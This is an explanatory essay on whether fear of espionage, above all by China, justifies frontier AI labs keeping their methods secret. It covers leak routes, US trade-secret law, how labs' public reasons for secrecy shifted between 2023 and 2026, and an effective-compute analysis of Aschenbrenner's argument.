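# Espionage and theft prevention as a reason for secrecy in AI research

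## What AI labs keep secret and how it can leave the building

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They once published most of their methods and now keep many of them secret. One reason given for the secrecy is that foreign states, above all China, would copy published methods and try to steal unpublished ones. The strength of this espionage argument depends on what the labs are hiding, since chip designs, trained models and ideas leak in different ways and differ in value to a thief.

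Open publication was normal until about 2022. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. OpenAI published its formulas for how performance grows with model size and data in 2020, and its recipe for training a model on human feedback in early 2022. After that, labs published fewer papers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the change at OpenAI, which released GPT-3 with a long research paper but GPT-4 with a report that omitted the model's architecture and size, hardware, amount of computing, dataset construction and training method. For later models, OpenAI has published only scattered launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents on a model's abilities and risks).

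*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the least disclosed areas. The team rewrote many indicators and added new companies between the two editions, so some of the fall may come from those changes. But some developers also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

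Labs now guard even evidence of how fast their research is moving. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a description that covers American rivals as well as Chinese ones. Labs do sometimes publish such evidence. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its raw models predict text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI had already done the same, but Kaplan noted that labs rarely share such data.

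### What there is to steal

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April 2026 that AI labs' valuable assets are the models themselves and the three inputs that go into them: algorithms, data and hardware (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

A trained model is stored as its weights, a file of learned numbers that takes up several terabytes for a leading system. Anyone who copies the file can run and modify the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Training data is also bulky, and includes trillions of words of scraped text, examples that people wrote for particular uses, and large collections of ratings comparing model answers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes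 of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US labs.

Chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those. Labs also keep data-centre designs secret, which show how to join thousands of chips into one machine that can train a large model. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole files of both kinds in 2022 and 2023. They described Google's own AI chips, a custom network card and the software that coordinates the whole system, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

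The remaining kind of asset is algorithms. A research paper describes methods but contains no weights or chip blueprints, so the dispute over publishing is mostly about algorithms.

### Algorithmic insights

The fullest treatment is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition includes both the idea and the working code, but excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and common knowledge of the field. An insight that is not public is an algorithmic secret.

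RAND sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. (The examples here are all public by now, which is why anyone can describe them.)

- Training insights concern how a lab builds the base model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the data they fed them; a smaller model with more text gives a better result for the same computing budget.
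- Post-training insights improve a base model after that first, expensive stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer.
- Inference insights make a finished model run faster or answer better. In speculative decoding a small, quick model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word itself.

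Knowing what fails can also be an insight, and the coding scheme for RAND's expert workshop lists it. A rival who learns which experiments failed can avoid paying to run them.

Weights are hard to guard, but the task is familiar. A lab can keep the file on a few servers and watch for anyone moving terabytes. A training recipe, by contrast, may exist in code on a laptop, a design document, a chat thread, a slide for management and the memories of a dozen researchers, so securing one of these doesn't protect the others.

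According to RAND, how exposed an insight is depends on four properties: its size, how many employees need it for their work, the medium it is stored in, and how easily outsiders can observe it. A tuning trick fits into a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to memorize. The medium determines how a spy would go after the insight. Anyone who used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers) could see that such a model was possible, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Two further properties affect the insight's value to a thief. These are how well it transfers to other models and hardware, and its shelf life, meaning how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it.

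Even a small amount of leaked information can be valuable. Participants in the RAND workshop said that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A stolen insight can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they become outdated. An insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine someone stealing human-feedback training before its inventors described it in public. The theft would have improved every model the thief trained from then on, even though it included no model to run.

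### Effective compute

The usual measure of improvements in methods is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new method halves the computing needed to reach a given result, a lab has twice the effective compute with the same chips.

Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needs 10,000 chips in 2022. After two years of threefold gains, the same result would take about a ninth as many chips, or roughly 1,000. Equivalently, a lab with 10,000 chips and 2024 methods can train as though it had 90,000 chips and 2022 methods. US export rules keep some of the best AI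 chips from China, so a method that gets more out of existing chips is worth more to a developer there than to one that can buy more hardware.

The threefold figure counts all progress in methods, including those published in open papers, so secrets alone could have contributed at most that much over those years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute rose between 100,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Better pretraining methods may have supplied a factor of 5 to 50, and raw computing supplied the larger remaining factor. On those numbers, a stolen method makes a limited stock of chips go further but does not replace the chips.

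### Six routes to a foreign state

The simplest route is publication: the lab prints the method and anyone reads it.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology, which Toner classes as a theft of algorithmic secrets. Insiders, who already have legitimate access, may also pass secrets on for money, under pressure or through carelessness. RAND's experts worried about these human routes more than any others.

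Hiring is harder to classify because much of it is ordinary professional life. Researchers often change employers, sometimes across borders, and take what they know with them. Toner describes this as a frequent way for algorithmic secrets to spread.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It becomes "adversarial" when a company does it against the provider's terms to build a competitor, as US labs accuse several Chinese firms of doing. The copier needs only customer accounts, and it mainly gets the model's answers to use as training data, with at most hints of how the provider built the model.

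In the sixth case, nothing leaks because researchers abroad discover the method themselves. Toner told the senators that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that policy should not assume their progress rests solely on theft. This complicates the evidence on espionage, because if a Chinese model uses an American lab's unpublished method, its developers could have learned it from a spy or a new recruit, or discovered it themselves.

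### Withholding and securing

Secrecy can mean withholding a method, which is deciding not to publish it, or securing it, which is working to stop people from taking it. A lab can secure a method by guarding networks, vetting staff, and compartmentalizing knowledge, which means giving each person only the parts that their job requires. A lab can withhold a method without securing it, for example by cancelling a paper but leaving the draft in a folder that every employee can open.

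The two measures act on different routes.

| Route | Effect of withholding | Effect of securing |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Closes it | None |
| Hacking | None; the files are still there | Makes theft harder |
| Insiders | None | Limits what any one person can take |
| Hiring | None | Limits what a departing researcher knows |
| Distillation | None | Little, unless the lab also polices customer accounts |
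| Independent rediscovery | Removes hints, so may slow it | None |

Withholding a method makes it a secret, which matters for every route in the table because there is no point in guarding a method that is already in print. But withholding closes only one of the six routes, publication. Toner made a related point to the senators when she discussed disclosure rules. She said that commercially sensitive information is already vulnerable to espionage inside the companies, and that any estimate of the harm from disclosing it should start from that existing risk.

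The claim that China is stealing AI research is a reason for labs to improve their security. It is a reason to publish less only if publication would reveal something that spies and recruiters could not get otherwise, or could not get as soon. Most of the disagreement about espionage and openness is over whether publication does that.

### What US law counts as theft

American criminal law covers some of the six routes but not others. Under the U.S. Code, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Theft, bribery and electronic espionage are improper means. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful, so a foreign lab that rediscovers a method commits no offence.

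Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021), stealing a trade secret is economic espionage when the thief acts "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit" a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. A Chinese company counts as a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it, and the same test applies to companies from other countries. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 years for ordinary theft of trade secrets.

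The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts that cover California, allows that facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets, but excludes the skills and talents a person develops on the job. A researcher who changes employers may therefore use a sharper sense of which experiments are worth running, but the exact settings of the last employer's training run may be a trade secret. The law on distillation is less settled. The US labs treat it as a breach of their terms of service, and Toner says only that recreating a competitor's training data this way could potentially count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

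Because trade secret law requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, a lab that declines to publish a method but does little else to protect it may find in court that it never had a trade secret.

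## How the stated reasons for secrecy moved toward national security

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as its reasons for not disclosing how it had built the model. By 2026, leading labs were talking about protecting their work from China and other authoritarian states. But when labs explained why they had not published something, they mostly cited rivals and misuse. When they talked about foreign states, they mostly asked for better security, tighter export controls or limits on who could use their models, and hardly ever asked anyone to publish less.

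### 2023: competition and misuse

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", a line that Investing 101's *The Openness of AI* quotes. OpenAI did not specify the security concerns there. It might have meant stolen files, or a published method that would help somebody build a weapon.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) briefly cited the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models as reasons not to publish details of its methods and data. OpenAI also acknowledged that transparency had scientific value, and said it planned to give more technical detail to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh that value against competition and safety.

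The system card at the back of the report does mention foreign countries, but in connection with "acceleration risk", OpenAI's concern that labs racing each other would let safety standards slip and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters, who predicted that delaying the launch by another six months and publicising it more quietly would both reduce the risk. It also looked at GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products in other countries. Its list of things that could speed up a race included government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, export control agreements and know-how passed between scientists.

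That last item is similar to the worry about espionage, but OpenAI listed it as a cause of faster progress in general. OpenAI did not say that a foreign government might copy GPT-4, and did not connect the list to its decision to withhold the details.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that decision in two interviews the same week. He told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily a response to competition, because the company did not want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). He said safety would become a reason to limit information later, when models could easily do serious harm.

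Sutskever ranked the reasons the same way for The Verge. In Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He also called OpenAI's earlier openness flatly wrong, and argued that it makes no sense to open-source a technology that will become extremely powerful. He didn't distinguish open-sourcing a model, which usually means letting people download and run it, from the smaller step of describing a method in a paper. He granted that more people studying the models would help the field develop safeguards.

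Sutskever didn't mention China, spies or any foreign government in either interview. His safety reason could be stretched to cover them, since a hostile state might use a powerful model to do harm. But the espionage argument also depends on a claim he didn't make, that the withheld details would help such a state build a model it couldn't otherwise have built.

Other people suspected motives that OpenAI had not listed. Vincent asked whether the company was hiding its training data to avoid copyright suits like those that artists and the photo agency Getty Images had already brought against makers of image generators. Sutskever answered that training data is technology and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

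In the spring of 2023, people were arguing about whether secrecy would prevent misuse or only scrutiny, and OpenAI's critics didn't mention foreign states either. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained that nobody could judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what data had gone into it. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about the concentration of power, and said individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions alone.

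### 2024: hackers, weights and "democratic AI"

The following year, OpenAI wrote at length about attackers and wanted to protect a different asset. Its May 2024 post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes AI as a target for "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims". Security professionals would take that phrase to include governments, but OpenAI didn't name any.

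The post is about model weights, which OpenAI considered unusually hard to secure. A company can keep some valuable secrets offline, such as cryptocurrency keys, but it can make money from weights only by keeping them on machines that customers can reach over the internet. Researchers also need the weights on their own machines, which gives an intruder another way in.

OpenAI proposed six measures:

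- chips that keep the weights encrypted until the moment of use
- stronger isolation between networks, and between customers who share a cloud provider
- tighter physical security at data centres, including bans on carrying storage devices in or out and rules that require two people for sensitive tasks
- audit standards written for AI
- AI tools that help defenders sort through signs of an attack
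- overlapping defences, so that one failure does not expose everything, along with more security research

None of these involves publishing less. OpenAI even said that companies do security best through collaboration and transparency. A month later, its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlined how the company protected its research supercomputers.

In a July op-ed for the Washington Post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states, with no third option. He named Russia and China, and warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the American lead. If they succeeded, he expected them to build new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, noted that the op-ed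 appeared weeks after OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone would join its board's safety and security committee. Nakasone is a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, the main American agency for electronic spying.

The first of Altman's four proposals was better security against hackers who might steal "key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data". The other three were more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He said some training data and code might be too sensitive to leave the United States, which would limit where companies store them and who can access them. But he also wanted developers in friendly countries to have ready access to open-source models, because this would strengthen the American side. Altman used the contest with authoritarian states to argue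 for preventing theft and for some kinds of openness, but not to justify OpenAI's silence about its methods.

The security of AI research methods was getting attention elsewhere in 2024. US prosecutors indicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding in March, and in June the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that labs were failing to protect their most important ideas from China. In October, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made protecting AI research official US policy.

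The memorandum contains the clearest government statement from these years about the threat. The administration judged that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI innovation for their own national security. It listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking as techniques that competitors had used to collect American science. Its policy was to protect the intellectual property of companies, civil society and universities, with government help where needed, to keep the American lead.

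The administration also gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, to help agencies spot foreign threats to the AI industry. It gave intelligence agencies and other departments 180 days to find the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. It told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to proprietary information about training techniques and algorithmic improvements, among other things.

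By late 2024 the US government was treating unpublished methods, as well as model weights, as a national asset. The memorandum used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would greatly lower the cost of recreating a model's abilities. Weights always count, and training data and code sometimes do. In the passages on foreign intelligence, the administration called for protecting such information but didn't ask labs or universities to hold back papers. The memorandum listed research collaborations as a technique for collecting intelligence, which makes ordinary scientific exchange look riskier. But it also made bringing skilled foreign researchers into the country a national security priority, and continued a programme that shares computing power with universities and trusted collaborators abroad.

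### 2025: DeepSeek and the White House

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to perform very well for its cost, and let anyone download it. According to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek might have stolen its intellectual property. The allegation concerned distillation, so the asset at issue was access to OpenAI's models.

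Strong competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a reason to consider more openness. In a question session on Reddit, he called DeepSeek's R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in previous years (Fortune, 2025). Asked about releasing model weights, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that this wasn't the company's highest priority. Still, less than two years earlier, Sutskever had called open-sourcing a bad idea and predicted that everyone would soon agree.

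Six weeks later, the labs told the White House what they wanted from its planned AI policy. OpenAI brought up China repeatedly in its submission, including in its request for a copyright exemption that would let American companies train on protected works. In March, Fortune (2025) reported the argument that China was unlikely to respect American or European copyright rules and "already likely has access to all the same data", so the rules would hold back only American companies. In this argument, the rivalry with China was a reason to give labs more training material, not a reason for secrecy.

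That argument is somewhat at odds with Altman's op-ed, which described training data as something to protect from hackers. The two can be reconciled, because public text that anyone can scrape is different from a collection that a lab has cleaned, selected and paid people to label. But they show that the appeal to China could be used to support quite different requests. In its own submission that month, Anthropic used it to ask for more sharing of threat information between labs and intelligence agencies and for stronger security standards, which was closer to the espionage argument.

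Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some extremely valuable secrets about methods come down to a few lines of code. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, in an event titled *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His remark matters more for publishing than anything Altman had said about weights, because a paper could give such a secret away completely. But Amodei was asking for security, in the form of government help to protect these secrets from spies.

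In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration took up the security request by directing defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to work with American developers on protecting their innovations from hackers and insiders. It also encouraged companies to release open-source and open-weight models. The labs were tightening their internal practices by this time, with new access restrictions at OpenAI and stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind, but official policy left companies to decide what to release.

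OpenAI also had to explain how it would keep control of its models when it began offering to run them in other countries. In its security document for that programme, it promised to control access tightly, require its own direct approval for access, and carry out a review before each new deployment. The concern was again who could gain access to a model, and OpenAI responded with monitoring and auditing.

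### 2026: distillation and a delayed training run

In May 2026, Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper that made the fullest case yet for treating AI as a contest between political systems. It describes two scenarios. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies set the rules for the technology. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government uses AI for repression at home and cyberattacks abroad.

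Anthropic put the existing American lead at several months or more, and gave three reasons it wasn't larger. It said Chinese labs have very talented researchers, get around export controls by smuggling in American chips or renting time on them in other countries, and distil American models on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It didn't list published American research or break-ins at American labs as causes.

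Anthropic's view of algorithms helps to explain the omission. The company argued that better methods cannot replace chips, and that finding them takes a great deal of computing because labs have to run so many experiments. By this reasoning, a lab with more chips also gets more insights, and Anthropic expected to gain more from keeping chips from Chinese labs than from keeping ideas from them.

The paper did bring stronger language to the debate. Anthropic called distillation "systematic industrial espionage", although espionage traditionally meant taking something the owner had kept hidden, whereas distillation uses answers that the provider sends to its customers. Anthropic also wanted Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. It proposed tougher chip controls, more sharing of threat information among labs and with the government, and a push to sell American AI abroad,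 but it did not argue for publishing less.

Amodei returned to authoritarian states in the autumn while arguing for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) cited the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason he opposed a full stop. He also announced an action Anthropic had taken on its own.

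Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei, the company's CEO, explained the delay. Its two main purposes were to improve the security around the model's weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement the same day.

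A delay protects weights because nobody can steal a file that doesn't exist yet, but it also uses up lead time. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a noticeable part of either lead, so the delay is better evidence of concern about security than an op-ed, which requires almost no sacrifice.

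But the delay was about guarding weights and had no bearing on whether Anthropic should publish its methods. Amodei favoured publishing research that makes AI safer. He had always planned for Anthropic to publish its safety techniques so that other companies could adopt them.

### Public reasons and private motives

When OpenAI stopped describing its main models in detail in March 2023, it cited competition and safety, not espionage. The labs did not commonly mention foreign states in their public arguments until 2024 and 2025. People inside OpenAI may still have had espionage in mind as a reason in 2023, and it may have become a reason for later decisions.

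Some of the change probably reflects a change in audience. Sutskever was answering technology reporters who wanted to know why a company called OpenAI wasn't open. The 2025 submissions went to a White House that cared a great deal about beating China, so companies seeking copyright relief or new power plants had a strong incentive to mention China. The labs also had real reasons to be more concerned, including an indictment, a strong Chinese model and what they saw as distillation on a huge scale. A change in audience and a change in beliefs would produce similar documents, so it is hard to tell from them how much each contributed.

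It is also hard to infer a lab's motives from its actions. Under StanislavKrym's post about the delay, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage of work as it would have done anyway, which outsiders could not check. Keeping a method secret is even harder to interpret, because withholding a paper keeps the idea from Google, a Chinese lab and a would-be terrorist alike, so a lab that cares about only one of them can truthfully say it is keeping the idea from the other two.

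## The case for hiding methods from foreign states

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for guarding AI methods against China in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on keeping very capable AI under control. He expected labs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher, by about 2027. He thought superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, would follow soon after and give its owner a decisive military advantage. Kannegieter (2024) pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

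The security chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", is mostly about theft. Aschenbrenner thought American labs were about to discover the methods that would lead to AGI and were guarding them about as well as an ordinary start-up guards its software.

### Why methods come first

Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that better methods drive AI progress about as much as bigger computers do. In another chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computing to train as GPT-2. He infers from public information that more efficient training methods added another factor of 10 to 100.

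On those figures, computing contributed more. Aschenbrenner gets to rough parity by adding "unhobbling", his term for techniques that get more out of a model after its main training, such as letting it work through a problem step by step. In one experiment, people rated a small model with human-feedback training as highly as a model more than 100 times larger without it. Aschenbrenner admits that such gains are hard to put on the same scale as computing.

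Aschenbrenner also believed that labs were then working on the most important methods, because they were running out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a standard scrape of the web contains about 30 trillion without duplicates. To get past this "data wall", labs were trying to train models on machine-written text and through trial and error. He compared this to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by imitating human experts and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He thought that a country without an equivalent method for language models would be stuck, however many chips it had.

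Until then, Chinese labs had been able to build good models partly because the basic recipe was public. Aschenbrenner expected the gaps between labs and between countries to widen now that the leading labs had stopped publishing, unless the new methods leaked. A leaked method could not be made secret again. He predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

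He also argued that a longer lead would make AI development safer, which gives people who worry more about AI accidents than about China a reason to care about secrecy. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could stop for six months at a dangerous stage to check that its systems were under control, but he expected it to race on if its lead were only one or two months. Anthropic made much the same argument in 2026, saying that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It noted that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025.

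Aschenbrenner concluded that methods need strong protection years before weights do. A spy who stole GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have got a model that soon went out of date, whereas the methods labs were developing that year might be used to build AGI. He still wanted labs to start work on protecting weights immediately, because the necessary data centres and hardware take years to develop. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, which would let China catch up even from far behind.

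How urgent secrecy is depends on when AGI will arrive. Kannegieter objected that AGI by 2027 was too optimistic, and that leaders who believed they were in a contest with a three-year deadline could justify almost anything, including nationalising labs and keeping out foreign researchers. His examples of things AI could not do, such as reasoning and long arithmetic, are now badly out of date. But he was right that the timetable matters to the policy, because a government that expects AGI in ten years has time to try less drastic measures first.

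### How much computing a secret is worth

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and scores for how well each one predicted a standard set of texts. The paper uses a common formula in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. To measure progress in methods, it adds a time trend that allows the same size and data to achieve more in later years.

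If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every *h* months, a lead of *t* months in methods is equivalent to having 2^(*t*/*h*) times as much computing. The table applies this formula to Ho and colleagues' range and to Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb of half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year.

| Lead in methods | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months | Aschenbrenner's trend |
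|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8× | 2.8× | 5.3× | 3.2× |
| 2 years | 3.3× | 8× | 28× | 10× |
| 3 years | 5.9× | 23× | about 150× | 32× |
| 4 years | 11× | 64× | about 780× | 100× |

Aschenbrenner wrote that if American labs could defend their secrets, the advantage could easily be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. That corresponds to a lead of two to four years on his trend for algorithmic progress. But his discussion of safety assumes a lead of one or two years, which is equivalent to roughly 3 to 10 times as much computing power. Reaching 100 times would require a longer lead or new methods much better than the trend predicts. He thought a breakthrough that overcame the data wall might be that good, but this was a guess about methods nobody had found yet.

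The upper figure, a hundredfold, is also doubtful because it equals Aschenbrenner's best guess for all the gains in training efficiency between GPT-4 and the end of 2027 (his range is 10 to 1,000). Those gains would give the United States a hundredfold advantage only if Chinese labs discovered none of them independently.

He compared the value of secrets with the effect of American chip controls, which he thought might triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he roughly estimates this figure from chip prices. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as Nvidia's older A100. Nvidia's H100 was perhaps three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so a Chinese lab would pay two to three times as much for the same performance.

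If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, 13 months of progress in methods reduces it by a factor of three. If Aschenbrenner was right about the chip controls, leaking about a year's worth of methods would cancel them out. This argument is better than the one based on the hundredfold figure because it relies only on a modest lead and a measured trend.

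However, he was comparing prices, and chip controls also limit how many chips China can get at any price. He acknowledged that China's production volume was an open question. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector. A Chinese lab would need about 28 months' worth of American methods to make up for that gap, so a year's worth of leaks would help it a great deal but would not close the gap.

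The halving time is uncertain, as the wide range in the table shows. The estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, so it probably understates the value of methods as a whole. But Ho and colleagues found that growth in computing had contributed even more to performance than better methods had.

### Would security slow the labs down?

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security might slow American research, and uses a 10% slowdown as his example. He argues that keeping 90% of the progress as a national advantage is better than losing the whole advantage to Chinese theft.

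At the eight-month halving rate, American labs at full speed would improve their efficiency 8-fold over two years, and labs at 90% speed would improve it 6.5-fold. If China copied everything from the faster labs, the United States would have no advantage in methods. If the slower labs kept everything secret and Chinese labs found nothing on their own, the advantage would be 6.5-fold.

But Chinese labs also make discoveries on their own. If they worked at half the American speed, they would improve 2.8-fold in two years, and the advantage from secrecy would shrink to 2.3-fold, which is still better than nothing. Aschenbrenner's comparison is more vulnerable in how it treats security, since he contrasts labs that lose everything instantly with labs that lose nothing. If security measures slow a lab's research by a tenth and its methods are stolen anyway, the lab is worse off than it would have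 been without them.

He also expects the US government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thinks labs would suffer less if they tightened security step by step than if they waited and had to introduce military-grade measures all at once.

### Would the United States stay ahead anyway?

Aschenbrenner gives several replies to people who think the United States would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked, because its labs move faster. China might build more, since over the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It might also take fewer precautions. If the United States stayed only narrowly ahead, it would have lost the time it needed for safety. And if American labs were easy to steal from, Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal from them too.

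The reply about building has held up least well. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. Two years later, Anthropic argued that chips were the constraint on Chinese labs, and cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China's power stations alone will not overcome this limit, but smuggled chips, foreign data centres or better chip factories still could.

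Aschenbrenner rejects the objection that stolen notes are useless without experienced people. He grants that running a huge training job takes hands-on engineering skill that is hard to write down, but argues that Chinese labs already train large models and can develop that skill themselves. He says the recipe for a model, such as its design or the right balance between its size and its data, could be passed on in an hour's call.

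In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview from the same month, Patel pointed out a weakness in this argument. He asked why Chinese researchers wouldn't think of a method themselves if it was simple enough to fit on the back of a napkin. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and pointed to Germany's wartime nuclear programme, which pursued the wrong approach after the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, kept a measurement secret. Patel replied that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, so the gap might be small. Aschenbrenner said a two-year gap would make all the difference. When Patel doubted it would be that long, Aschenbrenner said even six months or a year would matter enormously.

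If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a six-month lead is equivalent to having only about 1.7 times as much computing. That lead would be decisive only if AI soon began improving itself so quickly that a lab six months behind had effectively lost. Aschenbrenner believes this will happen, and he told Patel that a year could separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superhuman one. Someone who expects steadier progress should put a much lower value on keeping a method secret for a few months.

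### Why labs would do too little by themselves

Aschenbrenner thinks labs won't guard their secrets without prompting, even though the secrets are valuable. He calls security a "tragedy of the commons", in which everyone would gain if all made an effort but each does better by leaving it to the others. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security loses ground to its American competitors. The benefit, a longer national lead over China, goes to the whole country, including the competitors that made no effort.

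Labs have even less incentive to pay for security when several of them know the same method, because China needs to steal it from only one. A careful lab may pay to protect the method and still see it stolen from a careless rival.

Labs have a commercial reason to keep secrets from each other, so they already spend something on protection. Protecting a method from a competitor mostly means watching who leaves and what they take, but an intelligence service can also bribe cleaners, threaten relatives and find unknown flaws in phones. Defending against that is far more expensive, and no lab earns the full return on the expense. This is the best argument in the essay for government involvement, and it would hold even if AGI were much further off than Aschenbrenner thought.

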